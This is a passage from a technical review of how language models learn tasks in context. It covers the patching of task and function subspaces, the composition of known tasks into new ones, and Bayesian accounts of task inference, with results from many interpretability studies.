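The size of the subspace suggests that it encodes more than the relation. Tang and colleagues used 34 relations, so directions that depended only on the relation would fit into 34 dimensions. Their estimates for Llama range from 61 to 74. The estimate fell as they added data but levelled off at 61 or 62, so noise is unlikely to account for all the extra dimensions. Those not due to noise probably distinguish between answers to the same relation, such as Paris and Rome.

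The layers where copying had an effect are also more typical of an answer. Copying the whole clean state had almost no effect before layer 15 and a large effect only after layer 21. In the middle of the network, swapping the whole state began to change the relation at earlier layers than swapping the subspace did. Those earlier layers therefore contain some information about the relation, in directions that a search based on answers doesn't find.

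Dumas and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the query as well as the task. They ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which also has 32 layers, on a prompt that translates "book" from German into Italian. They then copied the state at the last token, one layer at a time, into a prompt that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese:

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output | What the state transfers |
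|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Chinese word for lemon | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for lemon | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro", Italian for book | The whole answer |

There was only a narrow band of layers where the copied state changed the task without also changing the item. By layer 30, the copied state carried the answer. The models and tasks differ, but this is a strong reason to expect that Tang and colleagues' patch at the same depth also carries the answer.

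Their best evidence that the subspace encodes the relation comes from prompts that present five relations in three formats: symbols, full sentences, and questions with answers. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the states separate by relation and by format. Inside the subspace, the score was 0.411 for relations and −0.007 for formats, while outside it was 0.022 for relations and 0.173 for formats. The states inside the subspace clearly don't group by format. But a subspace that encodes answers could produce the same scores, because the right answer is the same in every format and the answers to one relation resemble each other, being all capitals or all languages.

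The two readings may be compatible. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, mainly in the same Llama model. They examined the subspace spanned by the output vectors of the possible labels. Some attention heads move the model's state towards this subspace, which favours the possible labels over unrelated words. Others rotate the state within the subspace towards the correct label. A subspace built from output vectors can therefore encode both the kind of answer and the answer itself.

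The subspace that Tang and colleagues found may work in a similar way. Moving a long way within it, from the region of capitals to the region of languages, would change the relation, and moving a short way, from Paris to Rome, would change the answer. The subspace would then be important for the task, but its importance wouldn't show that the model keeps the relation separate from the item.

In Tang and colleagues' translation experiment, the prompts have the model translate English words into French or Spanish without naming the language. Copying a 92-dimensional subspace from one run to another switched the output language in about two thirds of cases, compared with 72% for copying the whole state. Again, both runs translated the same word, so the subspace could carry either the target language or the answer itself. Taking the subspace from a prompt that translates "water" into French and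 copying it into one that translates "dog" into Spanish could settle which. The output "chien" would point to the language, and "eau" to the answer.

### From ten dimensions to a language model

Shai and colleagues expect the largest models to be under extreme pressure to factor their representations, because the number of dimensions a joint representation needs grows so fast with the number of concepts. The argument is convincing for a model's knowledge as a whole. Twenty concepts with ten possible values each would need 10²⁰ − 1 dimensions if represented jointly, but only 180 if represented separately.

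This argument is less convincing for the few concepts in one puzzle. In the geography puzzles, a joint representation of 40 countries and two kinds of answer would need 40 × 2 − 1 = 79 dimensions, and a factored one would need 39 + 1 = 40. Both fit easily into Gemma 2's 4,608 dimensions. The synthetic models also track states that change at every step under rules that stay the same throughout training, whereas a language model solving these puzzles must infer a new rule in each prompt. Real concepts, such as countries and their languages, are also rarely independent.

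*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* argues that training puts concepts that occur together, such as Canada and "capital", in separate subspaces because they would otherwise interfere with each other. This explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of space. Concepts that never occur together, such as Canada and Switzerland as the country of one city, can share directions without much confusion. The researchers trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time. The network put each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular.

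The same study divided the activations of GPT-2 Small into subspaces and found that different subspaces encode the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. A score from 0 to 1 measured how far the effect of patching a piece of information was concentrated in a few subspaces. It averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division. Because the method forces the subspaces to be perpendicular, the result shows only that such a division fits the model much better than chance. It can't show that GPT-2's concepts are naturally perpendicular.

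One experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a prompt that falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks for the field. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace affected the model's use of its own knowledge ("Physics"), while patching a 64-dimensional one affected its copying from the prompt ("Literature").

Other studies of pretrained models find partial separation. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tested analogies between words by adding and subtracting their vectors. Analogies about capitals and family members worked best in a subspace for meaning, while pairs like "quick" and "quickly" worked well in a subspace for word forms. Plural nouns worked in both. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) found that image embeddings split only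 partly into a sum of nearly perpendicular parts, one for each concept. Models with more of this structure were better at recognising new combinations of concepts.

Levinson looked in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for the geometry found in the synthetic models. If a model tracks the probabilities of three hidden states, its activations should fill a triangle with one state at each corner. Levinson tested whether position in such a shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups of features passed, and none of the three control groups did. The steering results were less convincing. The best candidate scored 0.42, but most of the others scored about the same as the controls, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

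Even a small geometric overlap between subspaces can have a large effect. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) compares how language models represent beliefs that a text asserts and beliefs that the models have to derive. For each kind, the researchers used training to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls it. The cosines of the three smallest angles between the two subspaces are 0.53 to 0.59, and the others are below 0.1. In models without further tuning, the subspace for one kind of belief could steer the other across most of its range, even though the overlap is only about 0.12 on Shai and colleagues' scale, which looks like near-complete separation.

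Low overlap is therefore not enough to show that a model can change one concept without changing another. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, researchers could measure the angles between the country directions of the layer-24 heads and the answer-type directions of the deeper heads. They would then need to patch each set of directions alone, to check that patching the country directions changes the answer from Ottawa to Bern and that patching the answer-type directions changes it from Ottawa to Canada's calling code.

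## Can models combine known concepts into tasks they have not seen?

If a model represents the country separately from the kind of answer, it should be able to combine the two even in pairings it has not seen. Researchers test this by withholding combinations from either the training data or the prompt. In *Learning to grok* (2024), each task has the form z = ax + by (mod 29), and the model has to infer a and b from examples in the prompt. Some pairs of a and b never appear in training. Other experiments leave the combination out of the prompt, though it may have appeared in training.

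### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors for simple tasks add up to one for a more complex task. Their inputs were lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), naming the first item's capital (Rome) and copying the last item (France). From these they calculated a vector for naming the last item's capital (Paris):

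last-capital = first-capital + last-copy − first-copy

This works if each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that specifies what to do with it:

(first + capital) + (last + copy) − (first + copy) = last + capital

If a vector also contains something specific to its own combination, that part doesn't cancel, and the result is off.

The researchers added the calculated vector to GPT-J's residual stream in prompts without demonstrations. For comparison, they extracted a vector from demonstrations of the combined task, and they also gave the model ten such demonstrations directly.

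| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalised word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

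The calculated vector was more accurate than the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, and more accurate than ten demonstrations on three. The most striking case was capitals, where it was almost twice as accurate as ten demonstrations of the combined task, even though none of the demonstrations used to calculate it showed that task.

Combining vectors hardly worked for antonyms and translation. The ordinary vectors for these tasks work on single words 48% and 45% of the time, respectively, so they weren't useless. But the extracted vectors also did badly, which suggests that the problem is partly in using a single vector for such tasks, not only in the arithmetic.

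All eight tasks combine selecting a word with transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works because selection and transformation are complementary mechanisms. The arithmetic is less likely to work for two transformations in a row, because addition gives the same result in either order. For example, the sum of a vector for "drop the last letter" and one for "reverse the word" doesn't determine which comes first.

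### Why a mixture of tasks is not a composition

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave language models prompts that demonstrate several tasks at once. One prompt contained 20 demonstrations each of adding two numbers and writing the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. The researchers call this task superposition. The output is roughly a weighted average of what the model would do for each task:

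P(answer) = sum over tasks of P(task) × P(answer given the task)

A composition instead passes the result of one task on to the next:

P(answer) = sum over intermediate results of P(intermediate result) × P(answer given the intermediate result)

A model shown examples of two known tasks can split its probability between their answers without composing the tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to add a number from 0 to 9, keeping the number the same within each prompt. When half of the demonstrations in a prompt added 2 and half added 6, the model split its probability roughly evenly between the two answers, which are 22 and 26 for a query of 20. Composing the tasks would add both numbers and give 28. Adding 4, an intermediate offset like those Hong and colleagues produced by mixing vectors in their own small model, would give 24.

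The mixed prompts were new to this model, but it had learned each task separately, and the prompts demonstrated both. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep several known tasks available, but it doesn't show that a model can build a new one. Xiong and colleagues describe writing a sum in another language as a composition of addition and translation, but their prompts include examples of sums written in another language.

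In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the task vector from a mixed prompt lies roughly between the vectors of the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors also splits the output probability between the two tasks, but it gives irrelevant answers more probability than a mixed prompt does, so averaging is only part of the explanation. The superposition usually ends after the first generated token, and the model continues with a single task.

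### New combinations of trained modules

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, built tasks from parts that they controlled completely. Each task is a small neural network, and the model has to predict its output for a new input from examples of its inputs and outputs. The network's weights W are a weighted sum of six fixed sets of weights, called modules:

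W = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₆θ₆

All tasks share the same modules θ. Each task has a code z, six numbers that specify how much of each module the task uses. The training data omitted some combinations of modules, which were then demonstrated in prompts.

An ordinary transformer did fairly well on the combinations from training but failed on new ones. Yet a linear probe trained only on familiar combinations could read the task code of a new combination from the residual stream. The model therefore had the information to identify the new task but couldn't use it to carry out the task.

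The second design separates the two jobs. The transformer's output goes to a hypernetwork, a component that produces the weights of another network. The transformer can specialise in inferring the task code, while the hypernetwork turns that code into a small network that processes the query. This model succeeded on the new combinations.

The hypernetwork model's success depended on training tasks that linked the modules together. For example, if modules 1–3 only ever appear with one another, and so do modules 4–6, the model gets no examples of how to combine module 1 with module 4. With disconnected training tasks like these, it did much worse on new combinations. It also failed completely on a control task that didn't use the six modules, whereas the ordinary transformer had modest success. So the hypernetwork model had learned these particular modules rather than a general way to fit a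 network to examples.

The hypernetwork has the same form as the process that generated the data, so the researchers had built much of the solution into the model. They show that an ordinary transformer could in principle implement the same solution, but training didn't find it. Such a bottleneck may also help only on certain tasks, since *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* found little benefit across a range of others.

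### One addition module for numbers and variables

An ordinary transformer can sometimes recombine parts without a built-in bottleneck. *Assign and Add* trained a two-layer transformer to do addition modulo 59 on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 =", where the answer is 36.

They withheld about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 after c = 1 was missing too. They also kept some variables out of one of the two positions in the sum, so the model might see 14 + b but never b + 14. The trained model was right 99.4% of the time on the missing pairs and 99.6% on sums with a variable in a position withheld from training.

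The model looks up a variable in two steps. In the first layer, each assigned number receives the name of its variable, and the equals sign receives the names of the variables in the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers with matching names and copies them for the MLP to add. If the sum contains plain numbers, the equals sign attends to them directly. The state that enters the MLP is almost the same for "b + 4" after b = 3 as for "3 + 4", so one addition module can handle both.

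The model learned these parts in three phases:

1. In the first 5,000 or so training steps, it learned to add plain numbers.
2. It then learned to look up variables. Accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400.
3. By about step 16,000, it had corrected its remaining errors in looking up certain variables and could handle the missing positions.

A second training run showed the same jumps at different times. The order probably helps, because once the MLP can add, the second layer can reduce the loss by passing it the right numbers. The researchers proved a version of this for a simplified model. When addition and the first layer are already in place, a training step strengthens the attention from a variable in the sum to the number assigned to it.

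The model generalised addition to all pairs only if the training data covered at least a quarter of them. For sums of two variables, the data had to include at least one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers. Training therefore already combined looking up variables with adding their values, and only the particular numbers and positions were new. A pair left out of training, such as 1 + 3, mainly tests addition, because that sum never appeared in any form. A stricter test would train the model to add plain numbers and to report the value of a variable, but leave sums containing variables out of training.

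### A familiar sum plus one

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* tested six language models from several developers on off-by-one addition, in which 3 + 3 = 7. This task is probably rare in ordinary text, although nobody has checked the models' training data. The prompts demonstrated the whole task. All six models improved with more demonstrations, and the best two were nearly perfect with eight. In the main accuracy tests, the right answer never appeared among the demonstrated answers, so the models couldn't copy it.

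The researchers traced the extra 1 through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. By the equals sign of each demonstration, the model has already prepared the ordinary sum. At the next token, which is the answer, some attention heads attend back to the equals sign and seem to detect that the answer is higher than that sum. At the final equals sign, other heads, which the researchers call function induction heads, attend to the answers in the demonstrations and write the "+1" into the residual stream. Heads in the last two layers then seem to combine this signal with the rest of the model's state.

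To test whether off-by-one addition depends on the function induction heads, the researchers replaced the outputs of six of them with outputs from a run on ordinary addition. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The model can therefore lose the step that adds one and still add the two numbers, which is strong evidence that it computes the two steps separately.

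Each attention head computes only part of the "+1". For an input x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x − 1, and a third raises the scores of all digits above x. The researchers added the outputs of nine heads to the model's state on prompts like "2 = 2, 3 =", where the model would normally answer 3. Together, these outputs had the effect of adding 1.

The same mechanism operates when the model shifts the answer letter in a multiple-choice question, shifts letters in a Caesar cipher, or adds in base 8. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function induction heads are in layers 29–31, while the heads that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors are all before layer 20. The late position makes sense because the step changes a sum the model has already computed. In the two-step questions about facts, by contrast, models often failed because the second fact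 was available only in early layers.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar labels

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, propose the structured task hypothesis as a general explanation for such successes. It holds that a model uses the demonstrations to choose a sequence of tasks that it learned in pretraining, though the sequence itself may be new. They compare this with two simpler hypotheses, that the model only recognises a single familiar task or that it has acquired a general learning algorithm and applies it to the demonstrations.

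Researchers tested Llama 2 on text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. When they replaced the labels with random words, the 70-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, was close to chance with few demonstrations but above 80% with more. The random labels almost certainly made the task new to the model, so recognising a single familiar task can't explain the result.

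Li and colleagues then kept the original labels but transformed the text of the reviews. The model scored at or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. They argue that a general learning algorithm should handle both changes. But logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored only about 50% on the transformed reviews, compared with 41% for guessing. The transformed task may therefore be too hard for most methods to learn from so few examples.

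To support their hypothesis, the researchers tested 500 random sets of labels. They measured how well the model learned each set by itself, from pairs such as "positive" and its replacement, and how well it learned the full task with those labels. The two scores correlated at 0.34–0.42, so each explains only about 12–18% of the variation in the other. This correlation could also arise without composition if some words are harder for the model to produce as answers, which would lower both scores.

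The model learned more easily when the new labels were related to the original ones in a familiar way. On a dataset with many classes, it scored 96% when the new labels were synonyms of the originals and 60% when they were random. Labels reached through a chain of synonyms can also look random. For example, "company" leads to "firm", which in another sense leads to "adamant". For sentiment labels, the model still scored above 90% on such chains, though its scores fell as the chains grew longer. The researchers suggest that many labels that seem arbitrary could be compositions of familiar relations.

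In the tests of labels alone, every query had already appeared in the demonstrations with its answer. The model could therefore solve the full task in a simpler way, by classifying the review as usual and then looking up which word followed similar reviews. That would still be composition, but only the classification would be a task from pretraining, because the model would get the second mapping from the prompt.

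### New sentences and new symbols

Some experiments keep the task the same as in the demonstrations and change only the words. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on sentences whose word combinations did not appear in the demonstrations. The models had to find either the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", or its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates.

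Function and task vectors for finding the negation word worked about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3, on sentences that the models got right with ten demonstrations. Vectors for finding the scope of the negation worked 0–50% of the time. This may be because the scope often has several words, but the vectors also did badly when the model had to give only its last word. Success with the negation word is also weak evidence of understanding, because with ten demonstrations the models found it in 62% and 64% of all test sentences, about the same as a simple baseline (65%).

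Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether an operation can be moved from one set of symbols to another inside the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The sets were the integers 0–15, the letters a–p and the sixteen four-digit binary strings. The prompts state the operation, so the model doesn't have to infer it from demonstrations. For integers and letters, one test works as follows:

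1. Run the model on the integer 3, once with the instruction to give the next item and once with the instruction to give the previous one. Subtract the "next" state from the "previous" state.
2. Run the model on the letter i with the instruction to give the next item, so that the normal answer is j.
3. Add the difference from step 1 to the model's state, and check whether its answer moves from j towards h.

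The task in the second prompt is only to give the next letter, so the idea of "previous" has to come from the integers. A finished answer from the first prompt wouldn't help, because the item before 3 is 2, which corresponds to c, not h. Shan also made the change in layers 20 and 21, just before the layers where copied states began to transfer whole answers.

This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbol sets and operations to pass in two separate rounds of testing. To pass, a combination had to work in both directions, from integers to letters and back, and beat both random changes of the same size and differences taken from the wrong operation. Some of the other 35 were ruled out because the model first had to perform the operations almost perfectly. Twelve combinations met that standard in the first round, and five of them passed. Six met it in the second round, and three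 of them passed.

### Tasks with no prior probability

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses new combinations of concepts using the Bayesian theory of in-context learning. In this theory, a task's probability after the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well the task fits the demonstrations. If pretraining gives a combined task a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero no matter how many demonstrations are given.

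A model can get around this by following a plan that divides the task into familiar steps. It carries out one step at a time and feeds each result into the next, but errors accumulate. If each of five steps goes wrong at most 2% of the time, the whole task can go wrong up to 10% of the time, and a single unreliable step can spoil the result. The theory assumes that someone supplies the plan, so it doesn't explain how a model would find one.

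Models don't always need a plan to combine steps. In off-by-one addition, where the answer is the sum of two numbers plus one, Gemma 2 learned both steps from demonstrations and carried them out before writing any part of its answer. Perhaps models give some prior probability to combinations of known tasks, as the structured task hypothesis implies.

Tong and colleagues also consider instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task, such as "revert" for "reply". Suppose the instruction favours a wrong task by a factor of 1,000, while each demonstration favours the right task by a factor of 2. After ten demonstrations, the right task is slightly ahead, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Repeating the same instruction doesn't favour the wrong task any further, but adding a different misleading instruction with each demonstration can do so every time. This result depends on an assumption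 about how a model treats instructions outside its training, because the training data alone can't determine that.

### When recombination works

Some combinations look new but are equivalent to ones a model has already learned. For example, sorting a list and then taking its most common item gives the same answer as reversing the list and then taking its most common item, so a model that has learned one of these chains can solve the other without combining anything. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that models trained only on final answers seem to generalise when the training and test chains share such equivalences. The degree of overlap strongly predicts how well they do.

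Training on varied combinations of the same parts helps models handle combinations that really are new. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers to apply chains of up to five functions to a string of symbols. The prompts name the functions, so only their combination can be new. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains if each position has its own four functions and the option of doing nothing, and 21⁵, or about 4 million, if any of the 20 functions can go in any position. After training on a small number of chains, the models could apply many more. But when the training data always kept functions in the same positions, the models failed on some chains that put them in different ones. The hypernetwork model similarly needed training tasks that linked all its modules.

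The parts also need a common format. In *Assign and Add*, the MLP can add the values of variables because they reach it in the same form as plain numbers. Identity bridges seem to help with two-step facts for the same reason. Kobayashi and colleagues tested an ordinary transformer that represented the task code, but apparently not in a form its later layers could use for new combinations.

Writing down intermediate results solves the format problem, because each result becomes text that the model can process like any other input. It also gives the model another pass through all its layers. Ramesh and colleagues found that models generalised better to new chains of functions when they wrote out each function's result than when they gave only the final answer.

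Prompts that demonstrate only the component tasks can help a model solve the combined task. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a double exponential task that combines two single exponentials in modular arithmetic. Models trained on prompts that included the single exponentials could solve new combinations without any demonstration of the combined task. Their internal strategies varied with the arrangement of the subtasks, even though the training tasks were similar.

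## Does in-context learning infer the concept behind the examples?

In the Bayesian theory of in-context learning, a model answers a new case by averaging over every concept that the demonstrations leave plausible, so it doesn't need to settle on one.

### Averaging over possible concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that training on coherent documents teaches a model to infer the concept behind a text, and that the model does the same with a prompt. For example, a short biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that recognises a biography can better predict its next word. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model infers that a nationality follows each name and continues with "Polish". A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context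 Learning* (2023), credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and lists later versions that relax their assumptions.

The theory's central formula is a weighted average like the one for task superposition, except that the prompt now sets the weights:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

If concepts vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The last factor is the concept's posterior, which is its prior from pretraining multiplied by the probability of the prompt given that concept, then rescaled so that all the posteriors add up to 1.

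Suppose a model allows only two rules, "add 2" with a prior of 20% and "double" with a prior of 80%. Each rule assigns a probability of 90% to its own answer and 1% to each of ten other answers. For the query 5, "add 2" gives 7 and "double" gives 10.

| Demonstrations | Weight of "add 2" | Weight of "double" | P(7) | P(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only "2, 4" | 20% | 80% | 19% | 72% |
| "2, 4" and "3, 5" | 96% | 4% | 86% | 5% |

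The demonstration "2, 4" fits both rules equally well, so it doesn't change the odds. "3, 5" is 90 times as likely under "add 2" as under "double", so the odds of "add 2" rise from 1:4 to 22.5:1. The answer 10 keeps a small probability because "double" remains possible.

Each further demonstration also multiplies the odds. If n demonstrations favour the true concept over a rival, the rival's relative weight shrinks in proportion to exp(n × r), where r is the average of log(p_rival / p_true), and p_rival and p_true are the probabilities the two concepts give to a demonstration. With r = −0.5, ten demonstrations reduce the rival's relative weight by a factor of about 150.

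Prompts don't look like documents, which is a problem for the theory. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such improbable jumps could lead the model to infer the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as demonstrations accumulate, if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the error from the jumps. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence per jump. The inputs are also evidence, since a list of famous people already suggests biographies.

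To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. An LSTM reached 96%, so this kind of inference doesn't depend on attention. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, when they consisted of random transitions between tokens, and when the prompts used concepts absent from them. The theory doesn't guarantee success in the last case.

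The trained models only approximate the ideal. In the two-rule example, the order of the demonstrations can't matter, because the odds are a product. In the experiments, reordering four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10–40 percentage points. Some of this change could be correct behaviour, since the demonstrations are not fully independent under the theory's model of documents, but it is hard to explain such a large effect that way.

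The theory also describes only a model's answers. Two models could give the same weighted average even if one stores a probability for each concept and the other uses a calculation in which no part corresponds to a concept.

### Learning a task outside the stock

The main objection to this account is that models also seem to learn tasks that can't have been in their pretraining data. For example, Llama 2 learned to classify reviews when the labels were random words. Pan and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, distinguish recognising a familiar task, which is possible even when the demonstrations have wrong labels, from learning a new mapping between inputs and labels.

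The dispute may be over which possibilities the model allows, rather than whether it follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has learned three dice, which show a six 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. It is then given 60 rolls of an unknown die, 30 of them sixes. If it allows only the three known dice, its estimate is a weighted average of their probabilities, so it can't exceed 30% however many rolls it sees. If it instead treats every possible die as equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of (30 + 1) / (60 + 6), or 47%, close to the 50% found by counting the sixes.

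Retrieval and learning are both Bayesian calculations, and they differ only in the set of concepts they allow. Retrieval selects among concepts stored during training, while learning estimates a concept from the prompt. For learning, the model therefore needs to keep only a running count, not a list of stored concepts.

### Inside and outside the triangle

Two studies from 2026 found both modes in small transformers and traced them to different internal states. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* trained models on rolls of biased dice, Markov chains (sequences in which each state depends only on the one before), or examples of a linear function with six weights. The models had 6 layers for dice and Markov chains and 16 for linear functions.

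The researchers first used three tasks, such as three dice. They defined each task vector as the average state for that task minus the average over all tasks, measured late in long sequences. In the middle layers, a model's state was then approximately

state = overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + vector for the current token

where θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors and the weights β are never negative and add up to 1. Such a sum is a convex combination. It places the task part of the state somewhere in a triangle whose corners are the three tasks. Because the researchers had generated the data, they could calculate the exact posterior probability of each task and compare it with β. The two agreed closely as the sequences grew longer, with the state moving from the interior of the triangle towards the right corner.

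The model also uses its position in the triangle. When the researchers steered it with random mixtures of task vectors, the KL divergence between its output and the mixture's prediction (0 for identical distributions) fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Triangles in the same plane with relabelled or rotated corners gave much higher divergences of 0.14–0.20, so the position of each corner matters as well as the plane. The formula fits poorly in the last two layers of the Markov model, where it explained only 60% and 52% of the variance, because the effect of the task there depends on the current token.

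A new task doesn't fit in the triangle formed by the three task vectors, because they span only a plane, while a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently. The researchers proved that when new tasks vary along many more dimensions than the task vectors span, a model has to represent them outside that space to predict them accurately.

The models were trained on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare tasks, which made up the rest. Models trained with few rare tasks retrieved known tasks, while those trained with many learned to estimate new tasks from the sequence, and their states on new tasks became nearly perpendicular to the plane. The angle alone is weak evidence, because random directions in 128 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Removing parts of the state gives better evidence. The table shows how much of a model's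 improvement from context is lost when those parts are removed. Above 100%, the model does worse than it would without any context.

| Model | Task vectors removed: common tasks | Task vectors removed: new tasks | Other subspace removed: common tasks | Other subspace removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

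The researchers found the other subspace by optimising on rare tasks, so its large effect on new tasks is expected. Its tiny effect on common tasks is more informative, because it shows that the model can lose its ability to do new tasks and still do common ones.

Evidence from pretrained models is weaker. In 11 of 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, states for familiar word tasks, such as finding an antonym, moved towards their task vectors as demonstrations accumulated, while states for strange variants of these tasks stayed nearly perpendicular. In another test, researchers gave Llama 3.1 statements by one of three personas. That persona's weight rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. These weights look like a posterior, but nobody knows the exact posterior for a persona, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the model's states would change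 its output accordingly.

Some tasks don't have a task vector in this sense. In a fourth experiment, the hidden concept was a string of brackets scattered among other tokens. At positions that depended on matching a distant bracket, the concept and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the model's state. The model had to track its exact place in the string, so no fixed vector for the whole string could describe its state. This may also be why a single vector restored so little of the accuracy when language models had to count items in a list.

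### Identifying a source or counting transitions

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the circuits behind the two modes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states each. A model can identify which stored chain produced a sequence, or it can predict from counts of what has followed the current state so far. Identifying the chain works with a shorter sequence, but only for chains seen in training.

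All the models began by predicting from the overall frequency of each state. What they learned next depended on the number of training chains:

| Training chains | What the model learns after overall frequencies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To identify the chain |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To count transitions, and later to identify the chain |
| More than about 7,000 | To count transitions |

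The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because a model that still counts transitions might switch if training continued for longer.

Counting uses an induction head. The first layer records the previous state at each position, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies the states that followed them. This circuit works without representing the chain as a whole.

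Identification uses a task vector. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, the second layer's attention averages these vectors, and the last MLP combines the average with the current state:

task vector = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, task vector)

This is composition because the prediction depends on both a task-level concept and a separately represented current state. When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model predicted according to chain B. They also trained linear decoders to read the posterior over chains and the transition frequencies from the task vector. The results suggest that the vector encodes the posterior.

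The patch can't confirm this, because the model would predict like B whether the vector encoded B's identity or B's transition frequencies. Patching in a vector from a sequence generated by a chain outside the training set would distinguish the two. The model should predict like one of the training chains or a mixture of them if the vector encodes a posterior over stored chains, but could predict like the new chain if it encodes frequencies. At this stage the models fail on new chains, which fits the posterior reading, but they might also fail because the last MLP can't use unfamiliar frequencies.

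A task vector doesn't prove that a model is retrieving a task it learned in training. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that has a task vector but can't form an induction head. When they trained it on many chains and gave the vector roughly 100 dimensions, enough for all 10 × 10 transition probabilities, it predicted new chains about as well as counting does. In the same architecture, the vector can thus encode either the identity of a known task or a description of a new one.

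They explain the lower threshold as a competition between circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the training signal and so slows the other. As expected, the threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the development of the counting circuit, and rose about tenfold when they helped identification by telling the model which chain it was reading. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In the reduced model, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the upper threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that builds the task vector hardly changed it. Turning a task vector into predictions is apparently harder than forming one.

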